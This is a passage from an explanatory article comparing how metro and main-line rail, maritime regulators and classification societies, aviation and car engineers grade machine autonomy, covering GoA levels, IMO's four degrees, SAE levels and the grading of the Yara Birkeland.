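# How rail, shipping, aviation, unmanned systems and surgical robotics grade autonomy

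## What an autonomy grade is and how the industries disagree about it

An autonomy grade is a position on a scale that shows how much of an operation a machine performs without a person. Railways, shipping, aviation, the armed forces and surgery have each had to decide how much a machine may do alone. Metro engineers grade train operation up to 4, where trains run with no staff on board. In 2018 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, sorted autonomous ships into four "degrees", and carmakers use "levels" from 0 to 5. "Grade", "degree" and "level" mean much the same thing. Some regulators have decided against a scale, including those responsible for aircraft autopilots and, since 2026, IMO itself.

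### What a grade applies to

FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device independently performing a function that a human used to perform. A function is one task in an operation, such as steering, watching for obstacles or closing doors. A function allocation lists which functions a person performs and which a machine performs in each phase of the operation.

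People grade the autonomy of functions, vehicles and whole operations, and the grade depends on which of these they choose. For example, a ferry's autopilot might hold the course across open water while the officers watch for traffic and later dock by hand. Steering would get a higher grade than the ferry itself, because the autopilot does nearly all the steering but the ferry cannot sail without its officers. The crossing is automated in open water and manual in the harbour, so a single grade for it would leave out one or the other.

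The best-known levels, those for cars, apply to the smallest of these units. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an association of vehicle engineers, assigns a level to whichever feature is running. The same car may be at Level 1 when using cruise control on the motorway and at Level 4 when parking itself in a garage. For that reason, SAE International advises against the term "autonomous vehicles". IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) also applies to individual functions, even when people on board handle the others.

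### The four stages of a control action

Even a single function has parts. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided what a machine can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and action, and implementing the action. In collision avoidance at sea, for example, radar picks up an echo. A person or program works out from successive echoes that the other vessel will pass too close, chooses to turn to starboard rather than slow down, and moves the rudder. Either a person or a machine can do each of the four stages, so there are sixteen ways to divide this one function, not counting partial help within a stage.

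IMO has written the four stages into its code, which defines a control action as gathering information, analysing it, making a decision or carrying out actions. The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), whose members survey ships and write technical rules for them, had asked in *Definitions of terminology of MASS and autonomous systems* (2024) for "or" to be changed to "and". It argued that one control action consists of all four stages, whereas the draft made each stage a separate control action. IMO kept "or", so on a literal reading a system that only gathers information performs a control action.

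Home heating shows why all this cannot be reduced to one number. Suppose one house has an electronic thermometer, and the resident works out that the evening will be cold, decides to heat, and lights the boiler by hand. The house next door has no thermometer. The resident there feels cold, decides on two hours of heat and presses a button, and the boiler then lights itself, runs the pump and shuts off. Each household has automated one stage out of four, so a scale that counted stages would give both a 1. But the two systems fail differently. A faulty thermometer shows a wrong figure to somebody who can still feel the cold, while a boiler that fails to shut off burns fuel until somebody notices. Parasuraman and colleagues pointed out that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it, and can put new demands for coordination on the operator. Those demands depend on which stage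 is automated, and a count of stages doesn't record that.

### Automatic and autonomous

A thermostat in the second house would read the temperature, compare it with a setting, determine whether to fire the boiler, and fire it. All four stages would run without a person. Definitions differ on whether this heating is autonomous or merely automatic.

For ships, the classification societies took their definition of "automatic" from a technical specification of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which applies the word to a process that can function without human control under specified conditions. They defined autonomy as the ability to perform all four stages without human control. The thermostat meets both definitions, which suggests that the second is too easy to meet. In aerospace, *A Briefing on Metrics and Risks for Autonomous Decision-Making in Aerospace Applications*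 (Frost, Goebel and Celaya) takes a stricter definition from Bruce Clough, who wrote on the autonomy of unmanned aircraft. An automatic system, such as an autopilot, executes a plan exactly as programmed, while an autonomous one, such as an autonomous guidance system, can decide to act without outside influence. By that test the thermostat is automatic. The line is not sharp, since a guidance system also runs a program, but it makes the third stage, deciding, the one that matters.

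IMO adopted a definition close to this. While IMO was drafting its code, Denmark proposed a much more ambitious one, covering functions that perceive, learn and reason in "complex and open-ended environments", with a phrase about self-awareness left in square brackets for further debate. The adopted text requires only that processes or equipment determine control actions without human intervention under specified conditions, and that their makers have designed and verified them to do so.

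American defence planners use "autonomy" more loosely, to cover both automatic and self-governing action. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, defines it as a capability that lets a particular action be automatic or, within set boundaries, "self-governing" (quoted in Bornstein, *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, 2015). The Board also stressed that human operators supervise all autonomous systems at some level, according to FAS's *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012).

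SAE International gave up on the word "autonomous" for three reasons. Robotics researchers had long reserved it for systems with the ability and authority to make their own decisions, but casual use stretched it until it meant no more than "automated". A car that relies on outside data is better described as cooperative. Lawyers understand autonomy as self-government, which no driving system has, because even the most advanced ones obey their users' commands.

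### Where the scales came from

The graded scales go back to undersea robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, examined how a human operator and a computer might divide the control of a remote underwater vehicle with arms and sensors, and they proposed a scale of ten steps. Divers were then nearing the limits of safe depth and no fully autonomous robot could replace them, so the practical cases all lay somewhere in between. Frost and colleagues reproduce a later version, from the work of Parasuraman and colleagues:

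| Step | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives |
| 3 | Narrows the selection down to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative |
| 5 | Executes its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then executes |
| 7 | Executes, then necessarily informs the person |
| 8 | Executes, and informs the person only if asked |
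| 9 | Executes, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

This version covers only the decision stage. Parasuraman and colleagues set no levels for the other three stages because they expected the technology there to change and found little research on how automating those stages affects people. In their model each stage has its own level, so a full description of a machine needs four values. The first six of the ten steps differ in how much say the person has, while steps 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the person is told afterwards.

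Other industries most often compare their own scales with SAE International's driving levels, first issued in 2014. At Level 0 the driver does everything. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, while the driver watches the road. A Level 3 system does all the driving in certain conditions but needs a person ready to respond when it requests help. A Level 4 system can bring the car to a safe stop without that person, and a Level 5 system has the same abilities with no restriction on where or when it drives.

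SAE International acknowledges that these levels combine the system's role with the conditions in which it operates. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, yet a Level 3 car that handles mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is considerably harder to build. The levels are therefore names rather than ranks, and a proper description of most features must include the operating conditions as well as the level. A new edition has been in preparation since August 2023, according to the project entry for *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* from DIN, the German standards institute.

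### What people use a grade for

The most modest use of an autonomy grade is to describe a system. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), which reviews ten years of the driving levels, credits them with giving engineers a common terminology. A grade works as a description as long as everybody knows what it describes. In *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, written for a ship insurer, Crossley (2026) reports that the insurer's members have begun to receive forms with a question about a vessel's "degree of autonomy", and that operators of entirely conventional ships do not know how to answer it.

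Buyers and designers use grades to specify what they want. A customer who orders a Level 4 shuttle is telling the supplier that no person will stand ready to take over. Choosing the right grade is harder. Under the model of Parasuraman and colleagues, a designer first considers how a given level would affect the operator's workload, situational awareness, vigilance and skills, and then weighs reliability against the consequences of wrong decisions and actions. Frost and colleagues note that Parasuraman and colleagues admitted the model lacked suitable rules for selecting levels or weighting the criteria.

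Lawmakers use grades to decide what to permit, or at least which machines a law covers. Some US states have defined "autonomous" in terms that roughly match Level 3 and above. The driving levels are least suited to this use. SAE International holds that no set of tests can conclusively establish a feature's level. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it intends the feature to do, so a Level 4 design remains Level 4 even during road trials in which a test driver has to supervise it. A law that granted permission by level would therefore depend partly on the manufacturer's own claim. Levels also do not measure safety, and SAE International warns specifically against calling a feature unsafe because it falls short of Level 4.

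### Operating limits, fallback and override

A few more terms recur in every industry, whether or not it uses a scale.

- An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a particular system or function can work as its designers intended, such as a type of road or a maximum wave height.
- An operational envelope (OE) is the equivalent for a whole vessel: the capabilities and limits within which it may operate normally.
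- A fallback state is a predefined safe condition that a system enters when it can no longer stay within its limits.
- Override is a person's power to replace the machine's action with their own while the machine is working.
- A takeover is a person assuming a function that a machine was performing, sometimes at the machine's request.

The meaning of "fallback" varies a little. SAE International uses the word for the response itself, which may come from a person or from the system, and its safe condition is a stable stop. Ships and aircraft cannot always come to a stable stop, and IMO allows a vessel several fallback states.

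A system's grade may also not match what happens during fallback. A Level 3 system depends on a person to respond to its request. If that person falls asleep, SAE International still classes the system as Level 3 and the person as responsible for the fallback. The level records the role the designers gave the person, so finding out whether people can actually fill that role requires other evidence.

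### The rival views

The industries broadly share these concepts, but they have taken five positions on whether a regulator or a buyer learns anything useful from a total.

- One scale is enough. Metro operators hold this view, as do researchers in surgical robotics, and IMO worked this way in its first scheme. Everyone can learn a single scale, and SAE International defends its own as a shorthand that saves considerable time and effort. The objection is the one from the heating example: machines with very different needs can share a number.

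- Autonomy has several dimensions, and each needs its own measure. American experts on unmanned systems took this route in the early 2000s with ALFUS, a framework built on three axes. It loses less information than a single scale, but it asks more of whoever has to do the measuring.

- Drop the scale, and list the functions and their limits. The main statement of the case against levels is the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). IMO's code of 2026 works this way for cargo ships, with approval resting on what each function does and the conditions in which it can do it safely.

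- Let the severity of failure decide. Regulators of aircraft autopilots begin with the failure condition, meaning the effect of a fault on the aircraft and the people in it. From its severity they derive an assurance level, which is the amount of evidence of correct design that they demand. How much the autopilot does alone matters only through what happens when it goes wrong. Civil drone rules have a related logic, with permission depending on the risk of the flight.

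- Join a scale to severity. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, sorts artificial intelligence into Level 1, which assists a person, Level 2, which cooperates with one, and a further Level 3. What it would ask of a developer depends both on that level and on how bad a failure could be. This keeps the convenience of a number without letting the number decide alone, at the price of having two classifications to get right.

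## Rail: one scale for who drives, watches the track and handles emergencies

A single scale of autonomy works best for metros. Their trains run on fixed tracks closed to other traffic, so one short list of functions covers nearly everything that staff and equipment must do. The International Association of Public Transport (UITP) defined four grades of automation, GoA1 to GoA4. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) later adopted them, according to the French reference work Techniques de l'Ingénieur. Some engineers add a GoA0 for conventional trams.

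The standard IEC 62290-1, now in its third edition (*Railway applications*, 2025), defines a grade by how staff and the system share responsibility for the basic functions of train operation. UITP's *Automated metros* describes this as a transfer of responsibility from the driver to the train control system. Unlike a driving level for cars, a rail grade covers the whole job of running a train, including doors and emergencies.

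### Who does what at each grade

A companion standard on safety, IEC 62267, sets out the functions in a table. Its Slovenian edition is SIST's *Railway applications* (2010). The grades are also called on-sight (GoA0), non-automated (GoA1), semi-automated (GoA2), driverless (GoA3) and unattended (GoA4).

| Function | GoA0 | GoA1 | GoA2 | GoA3 | GoA4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensure a safe route | Staff (system controls the points) | System | System | System | System |
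| Keep trains apart | Staff | System | System | System | System |
| Ensure a safe speed | Staff | Staff, partly supervised by system | System | System | System |
| Accelerate and brake | Staff | Staff | System | System | System |
| Prevent collisions with obstacles | Staff | Staff | Staff | System | System |
| Prevent collisions with people | Staff | Staff | Staff | System | System |
| Control passenger doors | Staff | Staff | Staff | Either | System |
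| Prevent injuries between cars, or between platform and train | Staff | Staff | Staff | Either | System |
| Ensure it is safe to start | Staff | Staff | Staff | Either | System |
| Put trains into and out of service | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
| Supervise the train's condition | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
| Detect and manage emergencies | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System, control-centre staff or both |

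"Staff" means that staff are responsible for a task, even if equipment does it, so a GoA2 metro may well have automatic doors. *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), from Britain's regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, reprints the table but lists staff as responsible for accelerating and braking at GoA2. That looks like a copying mistake, since a GoA2 train drives itself between stations.

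A single grade is informative because the functions pass to the system in a fixed order. If each of the twelve functions could go to staff or to the system independently, there would be 4,096 ways to divide them. The table allows about a dozen, eight of them at GoA3, where three functions can go to either. Someone who hears "GoA2" therefore knows almost the whole allocation. Because each grade is tied to named functions, the rail scale avoids the problem of the two houses in the heating example.

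For each grade, the IEC classifies functions as mandatory or optional. It intends transport authorities to use this classification when they ask suppliers for proposals.

The last row of the table shows that staff in the operations control centre may manage emergencies even at GoA4, so "unattended" means only that nobody on the train is needed to run it. IEC 62290 leaves out GoA0, the bottom of the scale. Line-of-sight tramways come under a separate standard, IEC 63536 (*Railway applications*), which adds a "GOA1a" for lines where equipment supervises the train only intermittently.

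### The equipment beneath the grades

Three systems take over the functions in the upper half of the table. Automatic train protection (ATP) keeps trains apart and within safe speeds. Automatic train operation (ATO) drives the train, accelerating, braking and stopping it at the right place along the platform. Automatic train supervision (ATS) sets routes and keeps the service close to its timetable.

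ATO holds a train within a few kilometres per hour of a target speed, which the IEC gives as an example of control that is not safety-related. ATP applies the emergency brakes when the train exceeds a set limit, which the IEC gives as an example of safety-related control. Siemens' *Rail automation in mass transit systems* describes an arrangement in which the ATP monitors the ATO computer and corrects it if necessary.

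Many metros now link these systems by radio, in what engineers call communications-based train control (CBTC). RATP's *The Use of Radio Frequencies for Signalling Systems* (2016), by the Paris metro operator, outlines how it works:

1. Each train transmits its position to a computer responsible for one zone of the line.
2. The zone computer sends back a movement authority, which is permission to run as far as a specific point. It works with the interlocking, the apparatus that stops points and signals from being set in unsafe combinations.
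3. The ATP unit on board calculates how fast the train may go at each place and still stop before that point.
4. The ATO drives the train within those speeds, and the ATP brakes if the train exceeds them.

The calculation in step 3 uses a braking model that allows for a combination of worst-case conditions and equipment failures. Older signalling often detects only which section of track a train occupies. CBTC locates trains more precisely, so they can run closer together. But CBTC doesn't determine the grade. IEC covers lines with this kind of continuous supervision from GoA1 upwards, so a driver may still accelerate and brake a train by hand under CBTC.

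### Guarding the track

ATP prevents collisions between trains, but it does not detect a passenger who has fallen off a platform. Up to GoA2, the driver watches for people and objects on the track. At GoA3 nobody in the cab does this, so the step from GoA2 to GoA3 is harder than the step from GoA1 to GoA2, even though passengers might think the train "drives itself" at both GoA2 and GoA3.

Metros deal with this mainly by keeping people and objects off the track. IEC 62267 applies only to trains on an exclusive guideway, and its safeguards include physical barriers, intrusion detectors and controlled doors at the ends of platforms. The platform edge remains the weak point because passengers stand next to it. Operators can enclose the platform with screens whose doors open together with the train's, or leave it open and install a system that detects people on the track. Obstacle detectors on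 the train or beside the line can add protection.

IEC arrived at these safeguards by starting with the driver's job. *Railway applications* (2011), IEC technical report 62267-2, lists the basic functions of train operation and the hazards in each. For each hazard, it gives causes, triggers and possible safeguards to compensate for the missing driver or attendant. When the function is preventing collisions with people, the hazard might be a person on the track, the cause a fall from an open platform and the trigger an approaching train. Platform screens would prevent the fall, while a detector that stops the train would prevent the accident after a fall.

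The standard doesn't require a safeguard for every hazard. The transport authority and the safety regulator decide which risks they can tolerate and which safeguards to install, based on a risk analysis of the line. Two GoA4 metros can therefore have quite different equipment. The grade shows which duties staff on the train no longer perform, but it is little guide to how well the replacements work.

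### From GoA2 to GoA4: replacing one driver

A GoA2 metro already handles the route, spacing, speed, acceleration and braking automatically, but converting it to GoA4 still requires new signalling, a new or substantially modified train fleet and protection between platform and track, according to UITP's findings in International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025*. The Office of Rail and Road expects the converted metro to be at least as safe as a railway with human drivers and controllers. The table follows the Office's principles for what must take over each of the driver's remaining duties.

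| What the driver did at GoA2 | What replaces it at GoA4 |
|---|---|
| Watched for obstacles | Where safety requires it and as far as practicable, sensors look further ahead as speed rises and trigger the brakes |
| Watched for people on the track | Barriers and access alarms keep people out; unattended running stops if controllers know somebody is on the track |
| Opened the doors | The system enables them only when the train is stationary, braked and correctly placed at the platform |
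| Closed the doors | Obstructed doors reopen; after a set number of failed attempts, they stay open until an authorised person resets them |
| Checked that it was safe to leave the platform | The system requires closed and clear doors, no active alarm, and no obstacle beside the train or on the track ahead |
| Restarted after a stop between stations | The train must confirm that it is safe to move within a set time, or controllers treat it as failed |
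| Prepared the train for service | The system checks doors, alarms and outstanding maintenance restrictions |
| Made sure the train was empty before it went to the depot | The operator must still have the train thoroughly checked |
| Noticed faults | The train reports safety-critical faults to the control centre |
| Noticed a derailment | A detector applies the brakes and alerts controllers, so that they or the system can stop other trains |
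| Noticed a fire | An alarm brings up the relevant camera on the controller's screen |
| Talked to passengers and answered alarms | Every carriage has a two-way voice link to a controller, and a broken link itself raises an alarm |
| Led an evacuation | Controllers follow a prepared plan, with timings, for any part of the line |
| Felt the wheels slipping | The system detects low adhesion and alerts controllers |
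| Noticed damaged track or severe weather | Cameras, detectors or other checks must do this; after more than 24 hours without unattended service, a check train runs the whole line |
| Moved a failed train | The train limps home by itself, or a person drives it from on board, by remote control or with a recovery train |

The rules for passenger alarms cover decisions that a driver used to make. If a passenger sets off an alarm while any part of the train is still at the platform, the train must stop or stay where it is. If it has already left the station, controllers normally send it on to the next suitable place where staff and emergency services can reach it. Stopping at once in a tunnel could leave a sick passenger further from help.

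Many of the other replacements also rely on a person in the control centre. When an obstacle detector stops a train, an authorised person has to record the suspected cause, how it was resolved and that it is safe to continue. Community of Metros, a group of operators that compare their practices, found in a 2016 study that GoA4 requires staff to move from frontline to remote problem-solving. So conversion changes where people work and when they intervene, as well as how many functions they perform.

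A few duties in the second table are not named in the twelve-function list. The Office of Rail and Road points out that the mere presence of a driver helped railways notice track defects and bad weather, and respond to passengers' behaviour. Nobody needed to list these duties separately while a driver was in the cab, so they are easy to overlook when planning a conversion.

### Attended GoA4

Some metros equip a line for GoA4 but still put an attendant on every train for reasons other than operating it, such as customer service. The Community of Metros reports that RTSC presented this finding in 2015 and called the arrangement "attended GoA4". IEC's definitions are based on the assumption that any employee on board is needed to operate the train.

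Trains on London's Docklands Light Railway also carry attendants, but the railway corresponds to GoA3 because the attendants close the doors and so are part of train operation. The Office of Rail and Road nevertheless considers the railway technically capable of GoA4. To a passenger, a GoA3 train and a GoA4 train with an attendant could look identical, with an employee in the carriage and no driver's cab in use, but only the GoA3 train needs that employee in order to leave the station.

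A GoA4 label is therefore good evidence of what the equipment can do but weaker evidence of how many people the operator employs. Anyone comparing GoA3 and GoA4 lines on cost or incident response time would have to check which staff are on the trains.

### Why main lines mostly stop at GoA2

The European Union Agency for Railways' *Grade of Automation* adopts the metro definition for main lines but removes the words "urban guided transport". The grades therefore no longer assume the segregated track that made them easy to compare between metros. Gurnik, Matowicki and colleagues (2026), in *The Latest Advancements in Fully Automated Train Operation Incorporating EU-RAIL Results*, describe regional lines with ageing infrastructure, mixed freight and passenger traffic, no barriers along the track and frequent unprotected level crossings. A GoA4 train on these lines has to cope with cars and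 cattle, which segregated track keeps away from metro trains.

Semi-automated operation fits main lines more easily because the driver still watches the track. In Europe, the European Train Control System (ETCS) provides the train protection, and railways call its combination with automatic train operation (ATO) "ATO over ETCS". Trackside equipment sends the train its timetable and data about the line. The on-board ATO then calculates the most energy-efficient speeds that keep to the timetable within ETCS limits. EUG's *ERTMS/ATO Operational Requirements* (2023), written for a group of European railways, states that ATO "is not a safety critical system" and assigns any safety functions to ETCS or other equipment.

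That division of labour depends on the driver. If the data about the line do not match what the train encounters, EUG requires the ATO to disengage until it receives consistent data. This requirement applies to GoA1 and GoA2 but not to the higher grades, presumably because they have no driver in the cab ready to take over. The railways have agreed on the document only for GoA1 and GoA2, and include GoA3 and GoA4 for information while development continues.

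The grade also depends on both the train and the line, so an operator that orders "GoA4 trains" without upgrading the line doesn't get a GoA4 railway. EUG requires that a train always be able to run at the highest grade that it and the line both support. Equipment built only for GoA4 might not work at lower grades, and the train could then run automatically only on a GoA4 line.

GoA2 also has drawbacks for drivers. *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026), from the EU's rail research partnership, Europe's Rail, examines how work changes between GoA1 and GoA2. Its desk study of Swedish operations found that drivers shift towards monitoring and are more exposed to underload, fatigue and boredom. A desk study cannot establish how often this causes drivers to miss an obstacle, but the concern is reasonable because GoA2 relies on the driver's attention while removing much of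 the activity that helped to sustain it.

### What the higher grades add, and the trials of 2025 and 2026

EU law has included a common specification for GoA2 since 2023. According to Europe's Rail, the draft specification for GoA3 and GoA4 adds two main components: a perception component that replaces the driver's observation, and an automatic processing module that handles incidents in the driver's place. Gurnik and colleagues describe a system in which cameras, laser scanners and infrared sensors detect obstacles and signals, and a driving module turns the response into traction and braking commands. Satellite positioning and inertial sensors supplement ETCS's trackside markers and distance measurements, which alone may not locate a train accurately enough for driverless operation. A remote driver can take over if the automation fails.

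ETCS was not designed to respond to obstacles, so the engineers put an adaptation layer between it and the new equipment. This lets them add driverless functions without changing the ETCS core. The existing protection stays in place because the driving module may never exceed the limits that ETCS sets. The adaptation layer doesn't solve the harder problem of proving that the perception system will detect an animal on the track in fog.

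European engineers have tested prototypes on the Kopidlno line in the Czech Republic. Europe's Rail reports that in an earlier demonstration, one pilot train ran with eight configurations of interchangeable equipment. The team also tested two remote-driving configurations in situations including an unprotected level crossing and an obstacle. These tests showed that equipment from different suppliers could work together, but they provide little evidence about rare failures because they used a single train in selected scenarios.

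In 2025 the project planned its next test campaign, on about 20 kilometres of track between Kopidlno and Dolní Bousov. Gurnik and colleagues drew more than 20 use cases from the specifications, covering normal running, dangerous events and degraded operation. They fitted a converted railcar called EDITA with the new modules and scheduled the tests on the line for early 2026. Their paper sets out the test plan and gives no results.

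In the most recent trial, in Germany, Siemens Mobility, Deutsche Bahn and their partners in the AutomatedTrain project showed that GoA4 is technically possible on regular railway infrastructure, as Claij (2026) reported in September in *Siemens toont haalbaarheid van volledig autonome trein*. This goes considerably further than running driverless trains in a sealed metro, though showing that it is feasible is still some way from getting permission to carry passengers every day. Europe's Rail's *R2DATO presentation video for UITP stand TRA 2026* (2026) gives GoA4 as the target level for scalable automation by 2030. The programme also includes trams, for which engineers added GoA0.

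## Ships from 2018 to 2025: the IMO's four degrees of autonomy

Ships have no equivalent of the metro's closed track, and their crews do much more than steer. They fight fires, secure cargo, repair machinery and help other ships in distress. The treaties governing this work assume the crew is on board. In 2018 the IMO began checking which of its rules an autonomous ship could comply with, and adopted four degrees of autonomy as standard cases for that review.

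| Degree | Name | Who controls the ship |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ship with automated processes and decision support | Seafarers on board. Some operations may be automated and at times unsupervised, but seafarers are ready to take control |
| 2 | Remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board | People in another location. Seafarers on board can take control |
| 3 | Remotely controlled ship without seafarers on board | People in another location |
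| 4 | Fully autonomous ship | The ship's operating system, which can make decisions and determine actions by itself |

According to Crossley, the IMO did not design the degrees to classify conventional ships in service, and they have no mandatory status. The insurance forms that now ask ordinary shipowners for a "degree of autonomy" therefore use the terms in a way the IMO did not intend.

### Where the people are and who decides

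The degrees mix whether seafarers are on board with who or what makes the decisions. Separating the two gives six combinations, which the four degrees do not cover neatly.

| | People on board decide | People elsewhere decide | The ship's system decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seafarers on board | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 1 or 4 |
| No seafarers on board | Impossible | Degree 3 | Degree 4 |

A ship that navigates itself while a crew watches is hard to classify. It seems to qualify for Degree 4, because the definition does not mention people. But Degree 1 also allows unsupervised automation as long as seafarers are ready to take control. Most of the ships that their owners now call autonomous sail with a crew watching.

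A higher degree also does not necessarily mean that a machine decides more. Degree 3 differs from Degree 2 only in having no seafarers on board. According to *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, the 24-metre vessel Reach Remote 1 maps and inspects the seabed with nobody on board and operators on shore. That makes it Degree 3. A cargo ship that avoids collisions by itself while officers on board supervise could be Degree 1, although its software does more of the navigating than Reach Remote 1's.

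IMO described the degrees as non-hierarchical and noted that a ship could operate at one or more of them during a single voyage. For example, a ship's officers might take it out of harbour (Degree 1) and then hand control to a centre on shore (Degree 2). A degree therefore describes a ship at a particular moment, and even then its engine and steering may be at different degrees. Shipping Australia (2026), an industry association, warns that a degree label makes autonomy look more fixed and hierarchical than it is, and points out that IMO built its 2026 code around operations and functions instead.

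### Reviewing the treaties, degree by degree

In 2018, the three IMO committees responsible for safety, legal matters and port formalities began reviews that IMO called the regulatory scoping exercise, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026). The safety committee's review covered SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, as well as the collision regulations (COLREG) and the convention on seafarers' training and watchkeeping (STCW). Governments volunteered to review particular treaties, and other members commented on their work.

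The reviewers worked in two steps. They first took each rule at each degree of autonomy and chose one of four answers:

- The rule applies and prevents autonomous ships from operating.
- The rule applies, does not prevent them and needs no action.
- The rule applies and does not prevent them, but it may need amending or clarifying, or may leave a gap.
- The rule does not apply.

They then considered what to do about each treaty. The IMO could interpret the existing text or accept an equivalent arrangement, amend the treaty, write a new one, or leave things as they were.

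A SOLAS rule on autopilots shows why the way a rule applies could change with the degree of autonomy. In heavy traffic or poor visibility, it must be possible to establish human control of the steering immediately, and the officer of the watch must be able to call on a qualified helmsperson without delay. A Degree 1 ship can comply as a conventional ship does. A Degree 2 ship still has somebody on board to take the helm, but regulators would have to clarify whether the officer of the watch may sit on shore. At Degree 3, immediate control depends on a communications link, which may be slow or fail. A Degree 4 ship with nobody standing by could not comply.

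Four coarse categories were enough for this purpose because many maritime rules depend on whether a person is on the bridge, and the degrees separate ships with seafarers from ships without them. The categories would be much less useful for deciding whether a particular ship is safe, since two Degree 4 ships could have very different sensors, routes and emergency arrangements.

Ships could hold trials before the review finished. IMO issued guidelines for trials in 2019, and the European Commission's expert group later developed its own, according to IACS (2026). The classification societies had begun checking their own technical resolutions in 2017, before IMO started reviewing the treaties.

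### What the review found in 2021

The safety committee completed its part in May 2021. One of its most important findings was that "master", "crew" and "responsible person" had no settled meaning, particularly at Degrees 3 and 4. The treaties give the master many duties, including helping people in distress at sea, but the master of a remotely controlled ship might work in an office, and it was unclear whether a fully autonomous ship would have a master.

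The committee also left open whether a remote operator counts as a seafarer. STCW applies to seafarers "serving on board seagoing ships". Read literally, its rules on certificates, rest hours and medical fitness would cover an officer who steers from the bridge but not someone who steers the same ship from shore.

Other gaps concerned the physical work of a crew:

- Some rules require manual operation or an alarm on the bridge, where there may be nobody to hear it.
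- Others assume that people on board will fight fires, stow and secure cargo, and carry out maintenance.
- Rules on watchkeeping and on search and rescue need somebody to keep the watch and to carry out a rescue.
- Ships must carry certain information on board, which is of little use there if the person who needs it is on shore.
- The treaties had no requirements for a remote control centre.

Because the same gaps appeared in several treaties, the committee preferred to deal with them together. The IMO suggested a "MASS Code" with goals and functional requirements for all four degrees.

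A meeting in June 2023 answered the review's most contested legal question, which concerned the role of the master (Shipping Australia, 2023). A human master remains responsible whatever the degree of autonomy, and should intervene when necessary. In certain circumstances, one master could be responsible for several ships at once, or several masters for one ship during a voyage.

### The classification societies' scales

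Classification societies wrote their own scales because they have to inspect and certify actual ships. Shipowners can hardly do without their approval, since insurers and banks in practice require it (The Nippon Foundation, *World's 1st Automated Coastal Container Vessel (MASS) Enters Commercial Service*, 2026). Orca AI, which sells navigation technology, found that the societies' scales have between four and seven degrees, and that some include digital capabilities or the connection to shore.

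Lloyd's Register published a seven-level scale in 2016. Bureau Veritas and DNV each chose five levels. The three scales match roughly as follows.

| Division of work | Lloyd's Register | Bureau Veritas | DNV |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides and acts | AL0 | A0, human operated | Manual |
| The system advises, a person decides | AL1 with data from the ship, AL2 with data from shore as well | A1, human directed | Decision support |
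| The system acts with a person's active involvement or approval | AL3 | A2, human delegated | Decision support with conditional execution |
| The system acts, a person supervises | AL4 | A3, human supervised | Self-controlled |
| The system acts alone | AL5 if rarely supervised, AL6 if unsupervised | A4, full automation | Autonomous |

All three scales resemble the ten-step scale from research on undersea robots, and mostly concern who decides. They differ most at the top, where Lloyd's Register considers how often a person supervises, Bureau Veritas whether the system keeps the person informed, and DNV whether the person can intervene. For example, a ship might sail itself and report everything to a shore centre, where staff seldom look at the screen but can override the ship at any time. Lloyd's Register would rate it AL5, near the top of its scale, but Bureau Veritas would rate it only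 A3 and DNV would class it as self-controlled.

The societies also treat location differently. In 2019 Bureau Veritas added separate ratings for how much control people exercise on board and how much they exercise remotely, so its full description separates how automated a ship is from where the people controlling it are, which the IMO's degrees combine. DNV applied its scale to individual navigation functions from the start. Its newer class notations, in force since 2025, specify which group of functions is covered, how far the system controls it and whether the people in charge are on the ship, elsewhere or both.

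In 2022, the International Organization for Standardization published a vocabulary, ISO/TS 23860, under which a ship is autonomous if even one of its processes or pieces of equipment meets a definition close to the one the IMO later adopted. The vocabulary also covers fallback states and the operational envelope, which includes the control arrangements for different conditions. An engineer who uses these terms describes a ship by listing situations and who is in control in each. The list takes longer to read than "Degree 2", but the engineer doesn't have to choose one situation to represent the whole ship.

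### Grading the *Yara Birkeland*

The Norwegian container ship *Yara Birkeland* is a good test of these scales because its functions are at very different stages of automation. The 80-metre electric ship carries fertiliser for the chemical company Yara between Herøya and Brevik, an 11-nautical-mile voyage that takes about an hour. Yara says the ship can leave the quay, make the crossing and dock by itself while a navigator on board watches. Yara reported in 2024 that the crew still moored it by hand while engineers tested robotic mooring arms. Since then, a chief engineer on shore has begun to look after its machinery.

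With the crossing automated, the mooring manual and the engineer on shore, the ship would come out roughly like this:

| Scale | Crossing and docking | Effect of moving the engineer ashore |
|---|---|---|
| IMO | Degree 1, or 4 on a literal reading | The machinery moves to Degree 2 |
| Lloyd's Register | AL4 | None |
| Bureau Veritas | A3 | More remote control and less control on board, with the same degree of automation |
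| DNV | Self-controlled | None on the five-step scale, but the newer notation records the change of location |
| ISO/TS 23860 | No grade, only the conditions and who is in control | The description changes to show the new location |
| SAE International's car levels | Level 2 if the design relies on the navigator to watch, Level 4 if it does not | None |

The three societies grade the crossing similarly because they all grade by how far the navigator is involved. The crossing could fall at either end of the IMO's scale. The car levels again depend on what the designers intended, so the crossing could still be Level 4 even if a navigator supervises every voyage.

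None of these grades for the crossing applies to mooring by hand, which would be AL0, A0 or "manual".

### Norway: moving the crew ashore one job at a time

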